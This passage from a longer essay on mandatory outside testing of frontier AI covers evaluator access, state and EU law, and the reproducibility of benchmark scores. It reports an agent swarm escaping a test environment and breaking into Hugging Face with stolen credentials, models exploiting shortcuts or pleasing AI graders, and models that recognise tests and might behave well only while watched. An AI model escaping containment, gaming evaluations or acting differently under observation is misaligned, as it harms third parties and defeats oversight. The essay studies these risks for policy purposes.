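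Amodei (2026) also believes that competition can push companies toward responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. This is a real mechanism for voluntary adoption, but the only evidence here for its strength is his own account, and the practices that attract recruits may not be the ones that delay a release.

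A government could instead make developers liable for the harm they cause and leave the testing to them. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability is stronger when companies understand their risks much better than a regulator does. Regulation is stronger when a company could not pay for the harm it might do, or when its victims are unlikely to sue successfully. Both arguments partly apply to AI, since developers know far more about their models than governments do, but the worst harms could cost more than everything a developer owns.

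A mandate could also cost more than it saves. With the same invented numbers, a test that caught the fault only one time in three would prevent about $33 million of expected damage and still cost up to $42 million. The case for compulsory testing therefore depends on how good the tests are as well as on the developer's motives.

### What METR could see and publish

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the report that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the company's central estimate there as just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's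 leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was defensible on that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2. But METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the company had already crossed that threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

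Anthropic's redactions kept outsiders from settling the disagreement. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but praised the company for allowing the investigation at all. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which no private evaluator has the power to do.

Companies that grant access voluntarily sometimes redact little. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Anthropic could also veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, their review was fairly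 light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. A veto can also influence an evaluator's first draft, and readers would not see that effect.

Critics also doubt METR's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR.

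The point about staff has some force. According to Bot Mutiny, the eleven-week assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year's work for one person. Money seems less of a problem here, because METR received only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. METR's social ties did not stop it from publicly contradicting Anthropic in May and November. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish a disagreement but cannot make the company act on it.

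Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised METR "employee-like access" and named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. To meet Anthropic's conditions for independence, an evaluator must, among other things, hold no equity in the company it evaluates. Financial auditors work under stricter rules, which are set by law. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect the auditors' work.

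Amodei's model for embedded evaluators is bank supervision, in which officials work inside a bank and can demand its records. Bank supervisors keep most of what they learn confidential, so a legal right of access might leave the public knowing no more than it does now, but somebody with the power to act would have seen the evidence. Even that may not be enough, since Silicon Valley Bank still had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

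### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company depends on employees willing to talk. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, which published a detailed report in late August. By 1 October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

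OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the matter a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and that it gave him no further details. The researchers' letter said Balesni was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

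OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so an outsider cannot tell whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. A company with trade secrets needs such rules, even for conversations with an evaluator it has invited in. But the firings could affect other employees regardless of who was right. In the letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the three wrote that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been normal until the week before. If so, METR or any other evaluator would learn less from its next interviews at OpenAI, whatever access it had been promised.

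California's SB 53 protects employees who assess catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not when they report it to private evaluators. A mandate for outside testing could extend that protection to reports made to evaluators and specify what employees may tell them, which would also protect companies from disputes over what employees were allowed to disclose.

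### A commitment withdrawn

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its rivals did. It then dropped the unilateral commitment, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement, reported by *The Next Web*, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited Anthropic's decision to drop the commitment.

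Anthropic's reasoning may well be right, but it also supports a mandate. A voluntary promise is weakest when keeping it becomes expensive, and a promise to stop training is about as expensive as any a developer can make. A law would also bind rivals within its jurisdiction. Parliaments can repeal laws, but a company's directors cannot withdraw from a law on their own, as they can from a voluntary promise.

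### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did, must show this some other way. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models.

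Signatories must normally let independent outsiders evaluate a model that poses systemic risks. The Code makes exceptions if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, assess each new frontier model, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They could obey the law without letting anyone outside the company test their models, as long as they disclosed this.

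*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), defends this light approach as a way to gather evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasons, and public bodies check the claims. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. Illinois has a similar framework.

| | EU Code and AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
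|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August | In force since January | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Outside evaluation | Normally expected of signatories | Optional, but the developer must disclose its extent | Optional, but the developer must disclose its extent |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
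| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Europe's penalties are much larger than California's. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million in Europe but $1 million in California, which is about what it takes in every half-hour.

The American laws are also less secure, because a federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal SB 53, and Ziosi and colleagues were still advising California on how to implement the law in November 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for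 AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described federal legislation as largely stalled, but the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. A national testing law could add to the state rules or replace them with something weaker.

### What "appropriate access" could mean

The EU Code promises evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, without spelling out what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

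| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer also discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it, read its reasoning and switch off some safeguards | Its instructions, an outline of its training data and how its safeguards work | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also retrain it on chosen material and see the probability it gives to each possible next token | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
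| AL3 | Also inspect and change its internal workings | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Suppose an evaluator asks the public version of a model how to grow a dangerous virus, and it declines. The evaluator cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or was trained not to share it. AL1 includes a version without safety training, which should usually answer if it can. If that version also fails, an evaluator with AL2 access can retrain it on related material and see whether the ability appears. Evaluators can also often use the probabilities to estimate how likely the model is to pick the right answer, instead of asking the same question a hundred times and counting the correct answers.

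Deeper access is riskier for the developer and sometimes for the public. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think developers can control most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting each evaluator's permissions and using confidentiality agreements. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies, but found no case of outsiders getting AL3, which gives full access to the inside of a closed model.

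Time may be the easiest part of access to write into law. In 2025 the outside evaluators Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week an evaluator can run tests it already has, but has little time to design a new one, find out why it failed and run it again. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR later spent more than 50 working days at Anthropic without any legal requirement, although it was studying the company's research rather than testing one model before release. A legal minimum would mainly affect developers that offer evaluators only a week.

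The rest of the Code's standard is less firm. It accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative, which Charnock and colleagues match to their three levels, though they acknowledge that others may disagree. Because the Code bases best practice on what developers already accept among themselves, companies that all gave evaluators little access could to some extent keep their own legal standard low.

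### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's November essay would go well beyond the state laws. He proposed federal legislation based on five principles:

- compulsory risk assessments
- outside testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded in the companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building their successors
- control over the pace of the most advanced development.

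Under this plan, the government could block risky training. A developer might also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejected a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose test results. Under Amodei's plan, a result could stop or delay a company's work, so the evaluator's access and the test's accuracy would matter much more. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily, and in September it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. But a voluntary accord does not solve the problem that led Amodei to ask for a law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that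 his proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

### Objections to a mandate

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them against competitors. The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic statement of the idea, argued that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit.

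A mandate could favour the biggest companies because some compliance costs are fixed. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $100 million spends 20 per cent. A revenue threshold like California's largely solves this problem. It does less to reduce the risk that the biggest companies, which employ most of the experts, will help to write tests that suit their own models.

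The details of Amodei's plan do not all favour Anthropic. A compulsory wait for the strongest models would first hold back the leaders, including Anthropic, and give others time to catch up. Embedded evaluators, however, would add little burden for Anthropic because it already has them. Sacks's objection is a good reason to keep developers from drafting the tests, but a weaker reason to have no compulsory tests, since the companies already control the voluntary ones.

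Another objection is that the law would fix rules before anyone knows how to measure the risks. Suppose a law had required Anthropic to slow down once its progress reached twice the earlier rate. The main estimate in METR's assessment was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Lawyers for the company and for the government could each have cited a defensible estimate to support their side. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it in full would not have settled the dispute.

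This is a strong objection to automatic penalties based on a single score, but a much weaker one to compulsory access and disclosure, which can improve the measurements. Ziosi and colleagues describe the dilemma as a choice between entrenching ineffective policies and leaving society exposed while the evidence accumulates. Waiting is a particular problem when legislatures are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A legislature that slow will be late both in passing its first rules and in correcting them.

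The third objection is that a law applies only within its jurisdiction. Developers can withhold a product from a strict market, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some image-handling models out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. This reduced Europeans' access to the models but didn't stop Meta from developing them. Rules tied to a sale or release can also miss systems that a company uses only internally, which were the main subject of METR's November assessment. SB 53 partly covers these systems by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. California can require this because many of the leading companies are based there.

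### Whose tests the law would use

A legislature that wants compulsory tests can order an agency to write them, refer to a standard that a private body has written, or state a duty and leave the method to the company. Existing AI laws mostly combine the last two. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The AI Act treats a company that follows officially recognised European standards as complying with the matching parts of the law, and relies on the Code until those standards exist. A voluntary document such as STREAM or AEF-1 could therefore gain some legal force without a vote on its contents.

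The risk depends on how the law refers to the standard. If it adopts one dated version, the test may become useless while remaining compulsory. A 2021 law requiring developers to report MMLU scores would now produce scores that barely separate the best models. If it adopts whatever version is current, a private body can change the law's effect by editing its own document. Robert Morris worried about this second risk in 1782, when Congress set its demands for money in a coin that Spain could alter.

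Later American law handled the foreign coin more carefully, adopting the foreign specification but setting its own minimum weight and requiring regular checks. In 1793 Congress made the Spanish dollar legal tender at 100 cents if it weighed at least 17 pennyweights and 7 grains, or 26.89 grams. This was about 0.6 per cent below the full legal weight, which allowed for a little wear. Weight alone could not reveal bad alloy, but an act of 1806 required the Treasury to report assays to Congress every year.

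Britain had been less successful with a simple command. Queen Anne capped the Spanish dollar at six shillings in the colonies, and in 1708 Parliament backed the cap with six months in prison and a £10 fine for anyone who dealt in the coin at a higher rate. Many colonists ignored the cap. Enforcement depended on local officials and courts, in places where merchants wanted a higher rate to attract silver.

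The comparison supports a law that builds on existing practice and funds the checks it requires. But Congress chose a coin that Americans already used every day, and they had little to gain from disobeying. A developer facing a costly delay would have more to gain, as the colonial merchants did, and no test of dangerous capabilities is yet as familiar to developers as the dollar was to Americans in 1793.

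## Whether a test result can be checked as a coin could

Assaying was already an ancient craft when Spain fixed the dollar's weight and purity in 1497, so merchants could measure silver long before they agreed on a common coin. Sceptics of both voluntary and compulsory AI standards think developers and governments are wrong to settle on common tests before anyone can measure AI systems well.

Few of these sceptics seem to oppose every kind of standard, but several have made the arguments that such opposition would rest on. Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), argued that no fixed set of tasks, however large, can measure general ability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), argued that the harm a model does often depends on how someone uses its output, so testing the model alone cannot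 settle whether it is safe. For example, a polite email asking someone to open an attachment may be office work or the start of a fraud, and the model that writes it usually lacks the context to distinguish the two.

Some people who write standards concede part of the point. McCaslin and colleagues labelled STREAM "version 1" because they expected the science of evaluation to change. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the group of public institutes also known as NAAIMES, warns that rigid standards could encourage gaming or hold back better methods.

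### What a stranger needs

An assayer in Philadelphia could test a dollar without help from Spain, and a second assayer could repeat the test on another piece of the same coin. Both measured the same physical quantity, which did not depend on who measured it.

An AI score depends at least on the questions, the version of the model, the test setup, the computing budget and the scoring rule. A stranger who wants to check the score has to match all of them.

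Even the version of the model tested is easy to get wrong. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 72.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in its September 2026 results. An October version, whose name differs only by the number 1017 at the end, scored 78.1 per cent.

Two companies may also offer nominally the same model with different abilities, for instance because one has rounded the model's internal numbers to save computing power. *Best Practice*, a guide for evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore asks them to record which company ran the model. It adds that answers can vary even when an evaluator sets the model's randomness to zero, partly because of how a provider's computers group requests. So an honest rerun may not reproduce the original answers exactly.

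A developer can also retire a model that runs only on its own servers. Outsiders can then no longer repeat the test, whereas the owner of a dollar from 1772 can still have it assayed.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of simple games on a coloured grid. Nobody tells the model the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by trying things. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the same model scored 70.3 per cent with ARC Prize's standard setup.

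Both figures measure efficiency, not the share of games the model won. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number people needed when they first saw it. To score 100 per cent, a model must finish every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

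The human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to match than it may sound, because it leaves out people who got stuck. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

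The two setups use the same games but give the model different kinds of memory. In the standard setup, the model writes notes and chooses which ones to keep, and every company's model gets the same plain interface. The adapted setup uses memory features the developer built. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the private reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the record when it grows too long, a step called compaction.

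The 70.3 per cent score measures how efficiently GPT-6.2 Astra plays under conditions that its rivals share, which is what someone comparing companies would want to know. The 100 per cent score measures how efficiently it plays with the memory OpenAI designed for it, and might be more informative for someone planning to use the model through OpenAI's own products.

The choice of setup can change which model ranks first. By Faisal's figures, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard setup with 81.2 per cent. ARC Prize also lists it at 97.7 per cent, a score that puts it behind GPT-6.2 Astra and presumably comes from an adapted setup. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the widest gap of the three, scoring 97.5 per cent on the adapted setup and 49.8 per cent on the standard one.

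OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score rose to 38.3 per cent and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from settings that suit its models, but its complaint was reasonable, because a model that loses its reasoning after each move will look less able than it is.

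The computing budget matters too, and by different amounts in the two setups. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, the version released in September, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Cost | Adapted setup | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
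| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the standard setup, changing this one setting moved the score by 45 points, and a little reasoning did worse than none. With the adapted setup, it moved the score by about three points. The launch-day figure of 99.9 per cent was the best of six results, and the differences among those six may be partly luck. Readers can see this because ARC Prize published all twelve scores, but they could not have if a developer had published only the best one.

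The 99.9 per cent depended on the model as well as the setup, although The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credited the setup. A setup cannot play the games by itself, and with OpenAI's two memory settings the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 38.3 per cent on the public games. But it scored 95.35 per cent on those games with a more elaborate setup, in which Zeng and colleagues had it write a program for the rules of each game, test the program against what happened and use it to plan its moves.

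One model had now scored 13.3, 38.3 and 95.35 per cent on the same games. For the last score, Zeng and colleagues had the further advantage of being able to study the public games while designing their setup. If the model scored below 80 on a game, they also reran it with more reasoning effort and kept the higher score. Someone who saw only the three percentages would probably guess that they came from three different models.

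Mixing setups also distorts comparisons over time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the hidden games in July with the standard setup, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent in September with the adapted one, an apparent gain of 92 points. With the standard setup for both models, the gain was 55 points, still very large for two months.

### How much of a score is luck

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 independent tasks right. Another 100 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error, a measure of how much the score tends to vary by chance, is

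√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points.

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side:

70 ± 1.96 × 4.6 = roughly 61 to 79 per cent.

If an evaluator used this method repeatedly, with fresh tasks each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many tasks.

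The AAIMES Network gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 out of 100 with overlapping intervals, so the second may be no better than the first. But overlap does not always mean that a difference is luck. Suppose two models take the same 100 tasks and score 70 and 80, with intervals of about 61 to 79 and 72 to 88. If the second model solved every task the first one solved and ten more, luck is a poor explanation. If each of those ten tasks had been equally likely to favour either model, all ten would have favoured the same model only about once in 500 times. A reader can check this only with the results for each task, which a published average leaves out.

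The tasks also have to be independent. The 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, form 136 families of four close variants. If a model answered 97 per cent of 544 independent questions correctly, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points either way. But if a model that failed one variant always failed the other three, the test would be only as informative as 136 independent questions, and the margin would be about 2.9 points. The actual margin is presumably somewhere between the two.

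### Right once or right every time

The scoring rule can affect a result more than luck does. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on single tries but averaged 86 per cent for consistency, a gap that the scoring rule accounts for.

Some of that drop is plain arithmetic. If a model gets each question right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes fall at random, it will get all four variants in a family right

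0.97⁴ = 0.885, or about 89 per cent of the time.

The lower score can therefore come from the same mistakes as the higher one, counted in a way that matters more to someone who needs the model to work every time, such as a hospital using it to read medicine labels.

A criminal may need only one success. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing some harmful task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

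1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64 per cent.

Reporting only the 5 per cent success rate would make this model look nearly harmless. OpenAI recommends that evaluators also consider reporting the expected cost per success. At $10 an attempt, this model would cost the criminal about $200 per success.

A common standard could require evaluators to report several of these numbers, but requiring one scoring rule for everything would not make sense, because the hospital and the police need to know different things.

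### Secret questions

An assay uses up a speck of metal and leaves plenty for the next assayer, but a published test question can lose its value through contamination, because later models may train on it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize therefore reports the best scores only on tasks the public cannot see, which it keeps in two sets. When ARC Prize tests a commercial model, it sends tasks from the "semi-private" set to a company's servers, which exposes the set a little each time. The fully private set is for a contest whose entries run offline.

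Keeping test questions secret does not remove every advantage a model can gain from training. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers and did not mention the ARC-AGI tests. The model still referred in its reasoning to the colours that those numbers stand for in the public tasks. It had apparently seen many similar puzzles, although nothing suggests that it had seen the secret ones.

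Secrecy also makes a test harder to check. Researchers found the hundreds of near-duplicates in MMLU, and experts found the wrong solutions in six physics benchmarks, because both groups could read the questions. With a secret test, the public has to trust that whoever holds the questions has looked for such faults.

The AAIMES Network suggests a compromise in which evaluators publish some questions and hold the rest back as a control. Suppose a model scores 90 per cent on 400 public questions and 72 per cent on 100 hidden ones. If the two sets are equally difficult, the 18-point gap is far too large to be luck, and contamination is the likely explanation. A gap of three or four points would be weak evidence of contamination.

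The condition about difficulty matters. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 and 7.8 per cent on the hidden ones, but the gap could be due to contamination or just to the public games being easier. The network also advises holding back a large share of the questions, because a developer can use the published ones to generate similar ones for training.

### What the score stands for

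Even a test with perfectly repeatable scores may not measure what it is supposed to measure. Researchers call this a lack of construct validity. Assayers hardly had to worry about it because everyone agreed on what silver was, but people agree much less on what "reasoning" or "safety" is.

In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. About half were meant to measure concepts with vague or contested definitions. Only 16 per cent used statistical methods to compare models, so with most of the benchmarks, readers had no way to tell a real difference from luck.

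They also found benchmarks that mixed one skill with another. For example, a model may solve a logic puzzle but be marked wrong because it gave the answer in the wrong format. Its score then depends on both reasoning and following instructions, and a reader can't tell from the score alone which one failed.

Automatic marking can make this worse. NAAIMES warns that it pushes evaluators towards tasks that a computer can easily mark. The network wants them to compare a sample of the automatic marks with human judgements. This would catch bad marking, but it wouldn't show that a task was badly chosen.

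Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6 per cent for "alignment" on a test called GDPx, about four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which the model asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz thought the same model seemed "pretty misaligned", because it often did something other than what the user wanted and was very good at producing whatever an AI grader would like. An independent rerun might well confirm the score, but it would not settle whether what the test measures should be called "alignment".

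After GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent, ARC Prize wrote that it was not claiming the model was artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of ordinary life lacks.

### Abilities that a test misses

A model may be able to do more than an evaluator sees it do in a test. A test setup that retains too little information can hide an ability, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's safeguards can also hide an ability if the evaluator counts refusals as failures. When performance is still improving as the budget grows, OpenAI recommends describing the result as a lower bound on the model's ability.

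This is a serious problem for safety tests, because the reassuring result is usually a low score. Success at a dangerous task proves that the model can do it, but failure may mean only that the evaluator ran out of time or ideas.

Trying harder can also produce a misleading result. An evaluator who tries 50 prompts on the same questions and reports the best score will have picked a prompt that did well partly by luck. NAAIMES recommends choosing the prompts and settings on one group of questions, typically 70 to 80 per cent of them, and calculating the final score on the unused questions. It describes failing to do this as one of the most common and damaging mistakes in such work.

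A model, unlike silver, may also behave differently when something in the test suggests that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this, using software that recognised the official laboratory test and reduced emissions while it lasted. Repeating the test in another laboratory would have given the same clean result. Researchers from West Virginia University uncovered the problem by measuring exhaust on the road.

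Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, looked for something similar in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, Apollo created a situation in which the model understood that high scores might block its release or lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities. GPT-5.5 still answered nearly every question correctly, showing little sign of holding back. However, in 52 per cent of those samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the comparison samples.

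The result is mildly reassuring about GPT-5.5, which did well despite suspecting that it was being tested, but less so about testing in general, because a model that recognises tests this often could in principle behave well only during them. An evaluator cannot rule this out by reading the model's reasoning, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down. NAAIMES treats measuring such unspoken recognition as an open research problem.

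Independent reruns are little help here. If a model can recognise every evaluator's test as a test, the evaluators may all get the same wrong answer and take their agreement as confirmation. A better check would compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, but the developer usually holds the records of ordinary use.

### Logs, fixed setups and reruns

Supporters of common standards can reply that people found many of these problems because somebody had published enough detail. For example, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded ARC-AGI-3 games played by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, along with the models' reasoning. It found three recurring kinds of error that explained why both scored below 1 per cent.

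That analysis prompted OpenAI to study GPT-5.6 Sol's games. OpenAI saw similar confusion, but attributed much of it to the setup's poor memory and tested this explanation by changing two settings. ARC Prize now reports labelled results from both kinds of setup. The two organisations could have disagreed for a long time without learning anything if they had only had a score of 7.8 per cent to discuss.

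Reading the logs can also change a result. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the model's successes at first implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had completed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts. Once METR discounted those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

NAAIMES recommends keeping complete logs, along with the model's version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. It also regards preregistration as good practice, in which evaluators write down their plan and have others review and approve it before testing starts. Without preregistration, someone could run a test ten times and publish genuine logs from only the best run.

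A fixed setup also makes reruns easier. ARC Prize publishes its testing code, so anyone who can pay for the computing can run a model on the 25 public games and check whether the result looks right. Outsiders still depend on ARC Prize for results on the hidden games.

ARC Prize cannot read the private reasoning that the adapted setup preserves for OpenAI's models, whereas the notes in the standard setup are visible. GPT-6.2 Astra got its perfect score in the adapted setup, which reveals the least about how it played.

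### The nearest things to an assay

The AI results most like an assay are those a stranger can check from the model's answer alone. If a model factors a very large number, anyone can multiply the factors to check the result. Anyone can also check a mathematical proof if it is written so that a computer can verify each step. These checks work even if the developer is dishonest, just as an assay worked on coins from Potosí. They do not show how many attempts the model made or how much help it had from people, so they confirm the answer but not the model's success rate.

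Tests with definite answers are the next easiest to check, provided that the questions are public, the setup is fixed and anyone can download the model. A stranger can repeat such a test years later and should get nearly the same score. The main weakness is contamination. If the model was trained on the test questions, a rerun would reproduce the inflated score.

The result of a hidden test run by an independent body, such as the scored part of ARC-AGI-3, is more like the stamp on a coin than an assay, because outsiders rely on the reputation of whoever ran the test. A second trusted body could check the result by rerunning the test on the hidden questions, as the chief assayer in Lima tested coins from Potosí.

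Tests of safeguards are harder to check, because the result depends on how clever and persistent the attackers were, and later attackers may be better. Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability have the same weakness. Judgements about how a model will behave when it thinks it is unobserved are harder still to check. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models is also hard to check, because it relied on interviews and private records that no outsider could examine in full. For work of this kind, a standard can specify what evaluators must try, record and disclose, which would let outsiders judge how carefully the evaluators worked but not repeat the measurement.

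## Whether a test keeps its meaning once developers aim at it

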